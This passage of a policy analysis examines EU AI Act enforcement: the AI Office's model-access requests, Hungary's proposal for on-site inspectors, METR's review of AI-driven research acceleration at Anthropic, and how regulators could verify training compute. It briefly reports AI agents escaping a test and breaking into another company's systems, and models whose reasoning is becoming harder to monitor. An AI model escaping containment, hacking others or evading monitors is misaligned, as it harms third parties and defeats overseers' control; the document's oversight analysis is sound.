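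The November questions were more specific. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These are good questions, but the first is a little alarming, because a supervisor that receives reports of serious incidents should already know roughly how many there have been. Either the companies did not think the law required them to report every case, or they reported too little.

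### Why the cybersecurity agency got access late

Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model directly while European authorities had no hands-on access. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* quotes Regnier as saying that OpenAI had offered access proactively, but that talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage.

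Anthropic later offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By 10 September ENISA could use a newer model, Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that this was three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners. Cornelißen reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by then.

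Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has fully explained the delay in public. The simplest explanation is that until August the EU had no power to demand access and had to wait for Anthropic to agree. American restrictions on Mythos 5 in June may also have contributed, though no public evidence connects them to ENISA's wait. The Commission would also have needed somewhere secure to run the tests.

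Britain's earlier access also depended on goodwill. Anthropic later withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute before release, as Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). A legal right to access is worth having even if a regulator seldom uses it, because a company has less reason to refuse a request if it knows the regulator can compel access. ENISA's access became public five weeks after the EU acquired that right. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the threat of compulsion had helped.

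### No formal evaluation so far

There is no public sign that the AI Office had begun an evaluation under Article 92 by early December. ENISA's tests do not appear to be one, since ENISA is a separate agency and Anthropic offered it access before the Commission could compel access. In November, three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission followed its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

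The AI Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. The Board met on 18 November, and Uuk's summary of the meeting covers industrial policy, autonomous vehicles and the Board's own rules, but no evaluation of any model. The Office could have consulted the Board in writing, and the Commission might prefer not to announce an evaluation. Still, an evaluation of a model from OpenAI or Anthropic would be hard to keep out of the news for long.

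The law requires the AI Office to finish its correspondence first only when an evaluation checks compliance. It could open an evaluation into systemic risk immediately, without an alert from the Scientific Panel, and an agent that hacks another company is about as clear a reason as it will get. A better excuse for waiting is that the AI Office is new to supervising AI models. Under the DSA, the Commission opened its first proceedings, against X, roughly four months after the duties began to apply to the first designated services. The AI Office has now had its powers for about as long. But developers release models much faster than X changes its platform, so the same pace leaves the AI Office further behind.

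### Thirty-six people

The AI Office's AI safety unit, which is responsible for evaluating models, had 36 staff in July, according to Stan. Pisonero Hernández reports over 40, out of more than 140 in the whole office. The two figures for the unit probably come from different dates or ways of counting. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

DSA supervision also began with the equivalent of 36 full-time staff, and yearly fees from the companies it supervised let its staff almost quadruple by 2025. The AI Act has no such fee for model developers. The Digital Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the ordinary EU budget. It also lets the Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules for AI systems, but only after a successful case, and the Office needs staff before it can bring one.

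Outside experts could make up part of the shortfall. The Commission can choose them from a standing list after a public call, take them directly from the Scientific Panel, or hire contractors through ordinary procurement. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler, and opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes one for companies that build products on someone else's model, which may notice a problem before the regulator does because they use the model every day.

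ECAT's role in this work is unclear. Supporting the AI Office is one of its tasks, but no published account of the requests, the incident questions or ENISA's tests mentions ECAT. The Commission may be using ECAT's specialists without saying so publicly, or it may be building a second technical team alongside ECAT.

More staff would not solve every problem. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office still enforces the law largely against criteria that developers set for themselves. According to OpenAI's safety report, for example, GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused dangerous requests during tests of its capabilities. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. That is a cautious choice, but another developer could count refusals as failures, which would make its model look much safer. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become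 harder to monitor and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment (its tendency to behave as intended).

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers have to make such judgements. Each developer would have to declare and justify its choice at each point. This would make companies' results easier to compare and would require little new science. However, the list would not establish which choices are acceptable, and she thinks fixed safety standards are too much to expect while the technology is changing so fast. She concedes too much for some dangers, since the AI Office could at least require every developer to count refusals the same way.

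### Models that stay inside the company

The models in the Hugging Face attack escaped during a test, before any customer was involved. The AI Act's drafters did not make clear whether it covers such cases, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts that it does.

The argument that the Act does not cover them starts with Article 2. In the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU. The same article exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption puts testing out of the AI Office's reach. A recital adds that the duties for models should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes,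 provided those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Hennis (2026) similarly suggests in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required OpenAI's September report.

The AI Office also has good arguments on its side. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if everything inside the laboratory were exempt. The exemption for testing also ends when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's flagship was presumably on sale already. If so, OpenAI had to meet all its duties for that model, even while its own staff were testing it. The recital's exception for internal use is hard to apply to an agent that breaks into another company's systems, because the break-in can affect the rights of people there.

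The AI Office therefore has a strong case for examining models already on sale in the EU, but a weak one for examining models that have never left the company. This is a serious gap, because a developer could use its most capable model for its own research for months, with the risk that it escapes or is stolen, before the EU had any clear right to examine it. A release limited to partners outside the EU might have the same effect. The Commission has declined to say which versions of the models are available in Europe, so outsiders can't tell how much this gap matters for Mythos 5 or Astra.

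OpenAI and Anthropic may answer the Commission's questions without contesting its authority, and the issue could stay unresolved until the first fine. To avoid starting with that uncertainty, an inspectorate should have a founding law that covers a model from the start of training, whether or not the developer ever sells it.

### Hungary's proposal

In October 2026 the Hungarian government published an informal discussion paper that proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. The team would work inside AI laboratories while companies were still developing and testing their models, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development of a model they considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December, according to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026).

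Tanács pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for independent outside experts to take part in development and testing. The minister objected that companies' voluntary promises are not enough and that governments need to take over such initiatives.

On-site inspectors would deal with several of the AI Office's difficulties. They could see a model before release, hear about an escape the day it happened instead of from a later report, and ask the engineers why a test had gone wrong. They would also learn which tests a company had chosen not to run, which document requests are unlikely to reveal.

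The legal obstacles are large. Article 92 lets the Commission demand the same access as employees, but only to evaluate a particular model, not as a permanent presence. Article 93 lets it keep a model off the European market or withdraw it, which is different from ordering a company to stop training. The EU cannot post officials to an office in San Francisco without the consent of the company and probably of the American government. It could make accepting inspectors a condition of selling a model in Europe, but this would need a new law, and some developers might release their best models elsewhere.

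Staffing is just as difficult. If FAST put six people into each of five companies, it would need 30, almost as many as the whole evaluation unit had in July. They would have to be able to follow the work of leading researchers. People who spend every day with a company's engineers may also come to see its problems as the engineers do, so the teams would need regular rotation and a manager based outside the company who decides what to do with their findings.

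An on-site inspector with the power to halt a project costing billions would face enormous pressure not to use it, and the company would have a reason to hide bad results from the inspector. It would be safer to give the on-site team full access and a duty to report, and to leave the decision to stop development with officials in Brussels, who could act within days and would have to give reasons that a court could review. The Commission could try a smaller version now by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to let a few AI Office evaluators join the testing of their next models. Both companies have said they want outside scrutiny or have already offered the EU access, so a refusal would help show how much scrutiny they will accept in practice.

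## METR's review of Anthropic: inspection by agreement

The DSA makes designated services hire an auditor every year, but the AI Act puts no such duty on companies that develop AI models. Until the AI Office uses its power to evaluate a model, outside scrutiny of the most capable models depends on a voluntary code of practice and on reviews that companies agree to. METR carried out one such review of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, between August and October 2026. The reviewers saw data on models that Anthropic had not released, but they could not publish most of the evidence they found most useful.

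### What the Code of Practice asks for

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers developers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk as the Act defines it. A company that signs the chapter promises to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model, in addition to its own tests. After release, it must also give outside evaluators free access to the model for monitoring, including a version with few safeguards.

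The Code lets a company skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the company searched early for an evaluator (the Code's example is a public call open for 20 working days) and found nobody suitable. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

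The first exception means the company doesn't have to repeat the work for every small update, though the company judges whether the two models are comparable. The second could apply quite often, because few organisations can do this work. The company also chooses the evaluators, as it does under the DSA.

### What METR could see

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a review that no regulator ordered. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If models speed up work on their successors, regulators have less time to examine each one before the next arrives.

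METR's review lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got better access than it had expected. Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models and the date each model became available to most employees, which let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. But Anthropic could decline any request, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

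Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. METR disclosed the change but could do nothing else about it.

### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's method gives each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. It predicts the model's score on the benchmark as 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The values of *C*, *D* and *a* are those that best fit all the known results.

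METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

According to Brinsa, the interval covers uncertainty from errors in each model's score but not from the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

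Many of the benchmarks have also become too easy, which makes progress harder to measure. In the formula above, with *a* = 1, a model's score rises from 50% to 73% when its ability goes from matching a benchmark's difficulty to exceeding it by 1. When its ability goes from 3 to 4 above the difficulty, the score rises only from 95% to 98%, and a few errors in the benchmark's answer key could hide that difference.

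Interviewees gave conflicting explanations for the speed-up. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

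Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace of progress has doubled, it would have reached only 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

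The benchmark analysis alone does not justify much confidence in a doubling, because an equally plausible version gives a factor of 1.1, or hardly any acceleration. METR's judgement must therefore rest partly on its other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the best of it.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could say where Anthropic had removed evidence and whether a conclusion depended on it. The removed evidence included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast the company's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

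Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. It wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". A year earlier, METR (2025) had reviewed a different Anthropic report and found the company's redactions justified on balance.

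There is a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would worsen the problem METR was studying. But it would also help Anthropic's competitors. The public's interest in safety and the company's commercial interest therefore both favour secrecy, and an outsider can't tell which one was the reason for a particular redaction.

The DSA handles this better because regulators receive the full audit report, including anything left out of the public version. An AI inspectorate could likewise require the full version of any such review and decide for itself whether each redaction was necessary.

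### The company's own report

METR also examined the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

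METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because the uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2 and the public version left out Anthropic's own doubt.

The wording mattered because Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

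METR had also criticized the previous risk report. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research, but only because of evidence from outside the report. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### What a reader can verify

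Anyone with enough money can run public benchmarks on the models Anthropic has released and calculate how quickly the scores have risen. This would test part of the 1.9 estimate, but it would leave out the unreleased models, which made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a one-time jump. Readers can also judge METR's reasoning and see how much its answer changes under different assumptions.

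Readers can't verify the 80% share that METR attributes to AI, or the claim that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because both depend on internal records. They have to consider instead whether METR is competent and whether it had a reason to slant its findings.

METR has disclosed a good deal that helps answer the second question. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also states that it takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing credits from them.

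In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

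Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its criticism of the August report. An evaluator that publicly says a company may have crossed its own danger threshold is not behaving like a captured one. Gyges's point about authority is much stronger. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it faces a problem similar to that of DSA auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit.

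### Agreed review and compulsory audit

| | DSA audit | METR's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Mostly large accounting firms, which are good at checking records and procedures | Researchers who design tests for advanced AI |
| Access | A legal right to data, systems, staff and premises | Unreleased models' scores, internal metrics and interviews, but Anthropic could refuse requests |
| Subject | Every duty that applies, every year | One question, for eleven weeks |
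| Payment | The company pays | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Choice of inspector | The company chooses | The company chooses whom to admit |
| Publication | Compulsory; regulators get the full text | METR controlled its conclusions; Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
| Consequence | The company must adopt or answer each recommendation within a month | None required by law |

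The DSA auditor has the stronger formal position in almost every row of the table. Yet METR answered a harder question than most DSA auditors have attempted, and published the range of results that other assumptions would give. Several DSA auditors had full legal access to a recommender system but checked little more than whether its settings existed. Much of the difference comes from the reviewers' skill and their desire to know the answer, which are hard to create by law.

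Anthropic could drop the check on its computing power because the whole review depended on its consent. A law can stop a company from ending a line of inquiry it finds awkward. Without one, a developer with worse results could refuse any review, so voluntary reviews will tend to cover the companies with the least to hide.

### From visitors to resident examiners

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), but by mid-October OpenAI had not announced a plan to carry it out. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or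 evaluators.

Anthropic has since given six METR employees company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. The publication terms are better than those for the November report. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Anthropic still decides what falls into each category, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

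Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. But those examiners have influence mainly because the bank cannot ask them to leave, which the comparison omits. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support resident evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, wants audits of all leading developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest level is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest requires continuous checks, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. METR's assessment would sit towards the lower end, since it had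 a fixed end date and relied heavily on records that Anthropic supplied.

Grading would let a regulator match the depth of an audit to the danger. Readers could also see how much confidence to place in an audit, which the DSA's single standard of "reasonable assurance" has not shown them. But grading doesn't make audits compulsory. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers, but the governor vetoed it.

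The EU could get part of the way to regional inspection without a new law. The Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and METR has a small contract to advise the AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. If the Commission appointed METR or a similar group, the evaluators would have access backed by law and would report in full to the regulator. The Commission would first have to decide whether free computing credit from AI companies compromises the evaluators' independence.

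### The objections

Qualified auditors are in short supply. METR's website lists 27 technical staff besides its leadership, and they also investigate incidents and test other companies' models. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they examine, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Large consultancies could supply more auditors, but Accenture already has a business partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate customers, and similar ties weakened confidence in the DSA's auditors.

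Developers can also object that every additional person with access makes it easier for someone to steal a model's weights. Two incidents at METR show that outside evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that thieves had stolen a key to its account for public models in March 2026 and run up a large bill. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost no sensitive information in either incident but called both near-misses. In a separate post on confidentiality, METR (2026) says it limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them only by codename.

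This is a good argument against sending auditors copies of the weights, but it is only a weak argument against audits, because METR did its November assessment without using an unreleased model and resident evaluators can work on the company's own machines. Solaiman points out that reproducing a test may require access to the weights, but a second team could also reproduce the test on the developer's premises.

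The lack of settled standards is harder to overcome. Solaiman said that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare, and that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the surrounding software, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much can depend on a single technical assumption. Even without an agreed definition of a dangerous model, though, an auditor can notice that a company has counted a missing survey answer as a "no", or has told the public less than it wrote in private. Compulsory audits could begin with such checks while researchers work on the standards.

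Cost is the least convincing objection for the largest companies. METR's review took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Repeating a review of that size four times a year at five developers would take about 11 full-time staff. A full audit would cost several times more, since METR studied only one question. But donors committed around $71 million to METR in six months, according to METR's *Updates*, and Anthropic expects a valuation above $2 trillion when it goes public. The same audit could be a heavy burden for a small developer, which is a good reason to reserve the deepest audits for the most capable models.

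## Checking how much computing power a model used

To reserve the deepest audits for the most capable models, a regulator must first identify them. The AI Act sorts models by their training compute, whereas the Commission has never needed to count a platform's hardware. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose AI model, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, as the Act defines it, and the stricter duties apply. The developer estimates and reports this figure itself. To check it, an inspector may have to find out how many chips the company ran for how many days in a data centre on another continent.

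### What companies have to count

The European Commission (2025) published guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025, with an annex on estimating training compute. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer whose model reaches 10²⁵ operations has two weeks to notify the AI Office and must keep records of how it made its estimate. A much lower figure, 10²³ operations, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.

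The total covers more than one training run. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pre-training (the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text), generating synthetic training data, and later fine-tuning. A company therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into smaller jobs.

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the estimate may be off by up to 30%. A company that honestly declares 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold, might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, so its declaration doesn't establish which duties apply.

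A company whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to show that the model's capabilities don't justify the systemic-risk label, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds, so a capable model that needed little compute can still receive the label.

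The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law. Industry lobbyists asked for 10²⁶ in 2025, but the Commission kept 10²⁵ in its guidelines and appears to have left it there since. Epoch AI has warned that any threshold will capture many models unless regulators raise it over time.

### Two estimates of the same run

The guidelines allow a company to estimate how much computing power a model used from either the model's architecture or the hardware. An example with invented numbers shows how each method works.

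Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token: two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training software works out how to correct it. So the first estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

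The second estimate ignores the model and counts what the chips could do. The company used 20,000 chips for 50 days. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so they achieved 40% of that rate. There are 86,400 seconds in a day:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 50 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

The two results differ by about 4%. An inspector should ask for both because they come from different records. A company that understates one figure has to understate the other to match, and then account for the remaining chip time.

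Honest estimates can differ by more than this. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* (2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ operations in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Many chips also run at least twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so an inspector who assumes the wrong format could be wrong by a factor of two. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these the first formula should count only the active parameters.

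### A false declaration

Suppose the company declares 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. At the same speed, its 20,000 chips would finish that much work in about 13 days. The true figure is almost four times as high, too large a gap for repeated calculations or the 30% tolerance to explain.

The company would have to claim either that its chips ran at about 10% of their rated speed for 50 days, which would be an extraordinary waste of money, or that they did something else for 37 days. It would also have to claim that it trained the model on 3.75 trillion tokens when it had really used 15 trillion.

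The table shows the evidence each version would leave, assuming that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, and costs €2 an hour to rent.

| Record | Declared run, 13 days | Actual run, 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | 20,000 chips | 20,000 chips |
| Job logs | 6.25 million chip-hours | 24 million chip-hours |
| Power use | 8.75 gigawatt-hours | 33.6 gigawatt-hours |
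| Cloud bill | €12.5 million | €48 million |

The inventory can't expose this lie, since the number of chips is the same in both versions, but it limits how much computing the company could have done in a given period. Power readings are hard to falsify because the electricity supplier has its own copy. They don't show what the chips were working on, though, and a chip serving customers also uses a lot of electricity. Job logs identify the work, but the company writes them itself. Two companies hold a copy of a cloud bill, but a developer that owns its data centre won't have one. An inspector should therefore look for at least two records, held by different organisations, that agree.

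A more careful company would report its main cluster truthfully and leave out a stage of training that it ran somewhere else. All the records for the declared cluster would be correct. To catch the omission, the inspector needs a list of every cluster the company owns or rents.

### Anthropic's correction

When the Commission couldn't rely on platforms' own user counts, it used estimates from two market-data firms. This approach would probably fail for training compute. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had usually been too high. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In many cases it used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*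 (2026).

Anthropic had corrected such a guess before. In March 2025, according to a note on Willison's blog (2025), it told a writer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Developers keep their computing figures secret, so outsiders have to estimate them from clues such as prices and profit margins. In a forum discussion started by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ low-precision operations, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov thought that half as many chips was more likely. Such estimates can give a regulator a reason to ask questions, but they are much too rough to prove that a company crossed a legal threshold. Anthropic's disclosure is also self-reported,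 and no regulator has published a check of it.

### Compute as a measure of capability

Kaplan's post raises a larger problem for the AI Act. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his view that algorithms have improved so quickly that training compute is no longer enough to judge what a model can do.

Some of the best evidence that total training compute can be a poor measure of capability comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training. Yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that o1's reasoning training probably took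 less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. If so, adding up all the operations would make o1 look only slightly bigger than GPT-4o, although it is far more capable.

Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training could soon make up most of training compute, and total training compute might then follow capability more closely again.

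Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a capable model, which can bring it below the threshold. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ next year and 4 × 10²⁴ the year after, which is below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware lets more companies train ordinary models above it. Raising the threshold would exclude the ordinary models but also miss more of the dangerous ones, so no single threshold can solve both problems for long.

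For now the EU's threshold looks better chosen than its main rival, the 10²⁶ set by SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. Anthropic supported that law and called 10²⁶ a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the higher threshold could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Companies rarely ask for rules that would cover more of their own products, which makes the argument more credible.

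*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, while capability tests have to wait until the model exists. The same paper calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models trained with little compute could be dangerous and some trained with a great deal could be harmless. Compute works best as a first filter. A regulator could use it to decide which developers to watch during training, then rely on tests of the finished model. Kaplan proposes tracking a capability score after training, whether a model can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results.

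### What the EU can see

Besides the notification, the AI Act requires providers' technical documentation to state the compute, training time and energy they used. The AI Office can also request the records behind an estimate. These powers apply to developers anywhere in the world that sell their models in Europe, but they give the AI Office only the developers' own documents.

Energy reports give the EU a second, much weaker way to check computing power. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report their energy use and other figures every year. The 20,000 chips in the example, with their cooling, draw about 28 megawatts, so their data centre would have to report. A cluster of 2,000 such chips, which draws 2.8 megawatts and could reach 10²⁵ operations in about 145 days, would also be covered.

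The reports can therefore help officials find European sites that are large enough to matter. They can't show what those sites were used for, because they give yearly totals rather than records of individual computing jobs. At full load, the 28-megawatt site would use about 245 gigawatt-hours a year whether it trained one model, trained five, or only answered customers' questions.

Even complete energy reporting by European data centres would miss most of the relevant clusters, because Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI compute, according to CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*. The AI Office also can't enter foreign data centres. Cloud companies could confirm how many chips a developer rented, but the AI Act, unlike the DSA, allows requests for information only to the companies that provide models.

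### The open letter

The civil society groups that called for full enforcement of the AI Act in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, also partly addressed this weakness in their open letter. The AI researcher Stuart Russell was among those who joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about compute and test results. The groups also want the EU to support the international Technology Stability Board for AI that Canada has proposed.

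The letter is right about the gap, and the EU could start closing it without new technology. The AI Office could request both estimates, a list of clusters, and the job logs for the training dates from every developer that declares a figure between, say, 3 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. Few companies would need to answer, and a false reply could lead to a fine.

### Proposals for stronger checks

Researchers have proposed several ways to rely less on the company's word, most of which are forms of compute accounting. Inspectors calculate how much a data centre could have computed in a given period, subtract the declared jobs they have verified, and check whether enough capacity is left over for a secret training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* rates this method's feasibility as medium.

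The proposals differ mainly in where the evidence comes from:

- **Job logs.** Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log the chip-hours, chip type, owner, code and data for their research jobs. Each company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it.
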